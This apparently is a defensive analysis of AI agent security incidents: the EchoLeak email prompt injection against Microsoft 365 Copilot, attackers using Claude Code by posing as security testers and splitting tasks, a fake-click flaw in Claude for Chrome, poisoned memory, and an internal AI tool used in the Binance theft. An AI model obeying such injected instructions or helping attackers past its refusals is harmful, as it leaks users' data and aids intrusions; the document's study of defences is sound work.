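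### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a person's emails, chats and files. An attacker could exploit the flaw just by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with private material. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put some of that material into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the address to the attacker.

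Microsoft had a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and restrictions on where images could come from. Researchers got past all three. Microsoft learned of the flaw from them, fixed it on its own servers and said the flaw had affected no customers.

The data escaped while Copilot was displaying its answer, without a separate tool call, so neither a system that checks only tool calls nor a person who approves them would have caught it. FIDES, which tracks who may receive each piece of data, would probably have stopped the leak, but only if its developers had treated loading an image as sending a message.

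### The campaign run through Claude Code

In the intrusions Anthropic reported in November 2025, the hostile instructions came from the agent's own users. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The group connected the agent to hacking tools, and Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work. To get past the model's training, the attackers posed as security testers and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

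Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected.

The attackers themselves chose the agent's tools and approved the most consequential steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. Access limits and approval requests protect a company from its own agent, so they do nothing when the attacker runs the agent. The remaining defences are the model's refusal of harmful requests, the provider's monitoring of its users and the victims' ordinary network security.

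A separate breach of nine Mexican government agencies followed a similar pattern. Check Point says that a single operator used Claude Code to break in and explore the networks, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The AI tools ran 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That gives a provider plenty of activity to examine, but authorised security testers may run much the same commands. Check Point Research adds that attackers now put instructions for bypassing safeguards in a configuration file that the agent trusts, so they don't have to persuade the model again in each session.

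### The July 2026 demonstrations

Four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that these attacks all show that a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has access to someone's email, calendar and memory and can act.

In one of the four, Manifold Security showed that any other browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether the click was real, so a malicious extension could fake the click. The model received an ordinary task that seemed to come from its user. Training against injections would probably not have helped, because the attack needed no hostile text.

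Manifold rated the flaw high severity under default settings and critical if the user had told Claude to act without asking, because Claude would then read the data silently. Approval requests therefore gave some protection, at least to users who read them. The obvious fix is ordinary software that verifies the click.

Poisoned memory, which the July research also covered, needs a different check. Software that recorded where each note came from could stop an agent from authorising a payment on the basis of a note it took from an invoice weeks earlier.

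### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance published its account five days later. The main steps below come from Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Times are in UTC.

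1. **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, installed a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
2. **September:** A second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malware. Security software on the computer didn't detect it.
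3. **October 20:** From that computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's machine they found a credential for deploying software.
4. **October 29, between 17:15 and 19:56:** They logged in to the third engineer's computer and used the stolen credential to run a malicious program.
5. **October 29, 20:05:** The first transfers began. One cryptocurrency, worth 233 million units, left five wallets within four minutes. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56.

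Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains what the attackers told the AI tool to do. Since the attackers controlled an engineer's computer, they may have used the tool as that engineer. If so, a model trained to obey its user would probably have obeyed them. They may instead have planted hostile text for the tool to read, in which case training could have mattered more.

Binance noticed the theft through an alert about large transfers, when the money was already moving. It had chances to detect the attack earlier, because nine days passed between the use of the AI tool and the theft, and on the last day nearly three hours passed between the start of the login period and the first transfer. Binance says it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year, but even if this was the only one it missed, that success rate still allowed a theft.

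Binance suspended withdrawals in response, but the attackers had created authorisations that let them move assets outside the normal withdrawal system. According to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), the wallets had no single key that could cancel those authorisations at once, so Binance had to work out how to revoke them during the theft. It froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. A rehearsed procedure for revoking authorisations would probably have saved more. These findings are preliminary, and Binance has hired outside experts to review them.

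### How much AI mattered at Binance

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element of the Binance hack was that the victim had an AI tool the attackers could use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal says. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the fake interview. However, Binance's timeline supports Segal's list.

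Others give AI a larger role. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI was making hacking "so much easier". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this remark as blaming AI for the breach, but the quoted words are about hacking in general and don't identify anything that AI did at Binance. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicts that AI will soon strengthen thefts like this one.

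In *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames staff who let AI write their code. Landymore probably bases this on Radar Digital's account, in which the first engineer installed the tampered tool while setting up an AI coding assistant. But the installer would have infected anyone who downloaded it, whatever their reason.

The attackers may also have used AI without leaving traces. Check Point Research describes an 88,000-line hacking program that one developer built with AI in under a week, and says the AI's role became known only because the operator made a mistake. Segal's claim that the attack didn't need a model is therefore safer than a claim that the attackers never used one.

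The internal AI tool seems to have been an important link, because the attackers used it to get from an engineer with no known wallet access to two who worked on the wallets. Any internal tool with the same access might have worked as well. Whether AI made the difference depends on two things that are unclear from the published accounts: whether Binance had given this tool more access than it would have given ordinary software, and whether the model found a route that the attackers would have missed.

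### Which protections would have helped

The judgements in this table are inferences from the public accounts. Nobody has rerun these attacks with the protections in place.

| Protection | EchoLeak | Claude Code campaign | Claude for Chrome | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Possibly | Possibly, if the model had refused | Probably not | Probably not, if the attackers posed as the engineer |
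| Access limits | Probably, if they covered images | No, the attackers controlled the agent | Probably, with a check on clicks | Probably |
| Monitoring | Probably not | Exposed the campaign, but after some break-ins | Probably not | Possibly, during the nine days |
| Automatic response | Only if a detector had caught the email | Possibly, by suspending accounts sooner | Probably not | Could have reduced the loss |
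| Human approval | No, there was no request to approve | No, the attackers gave the approvals | Probably, if the user read the request | Probably, if a second person had to approve new software |

Access limits look like the best defence, but it is easy to identify the right rule after an attack. Microsoft already had rules about where images could come from, and EchoLeak got around them. At Binance, the most useful limits would have applied to ordinary credentials as well as to the AI tool. The exchange could have blocked the tool from reaching other engineers' computers and required a second employee to approve any program that could authorise transfers. The approval would have needed a separate device, because the attackers controlled three engineers' machines.

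The table also underrepresents the successes of existing protections. An attack becomes well known only after it has got past the protections in place, while attempts that a trained model ignored or a filter removed rarely make the news. EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's classifier could fail, but not how many hostile emails it had caught.

None of the four cases is a confirmed example of the attack on the accounts assistant, in which hostile text in an ordinary document makes an agent harm the person it works for. EchoLeak came closest, but it had no known victims. Such attacks may be rare so far because few companies let agents make payments unsupervised. Victims may also not recognise them. A company that finds a wrong account number in its records could easily blame a careless clerk, especially if its logs record the agent's changes under an employee's name.
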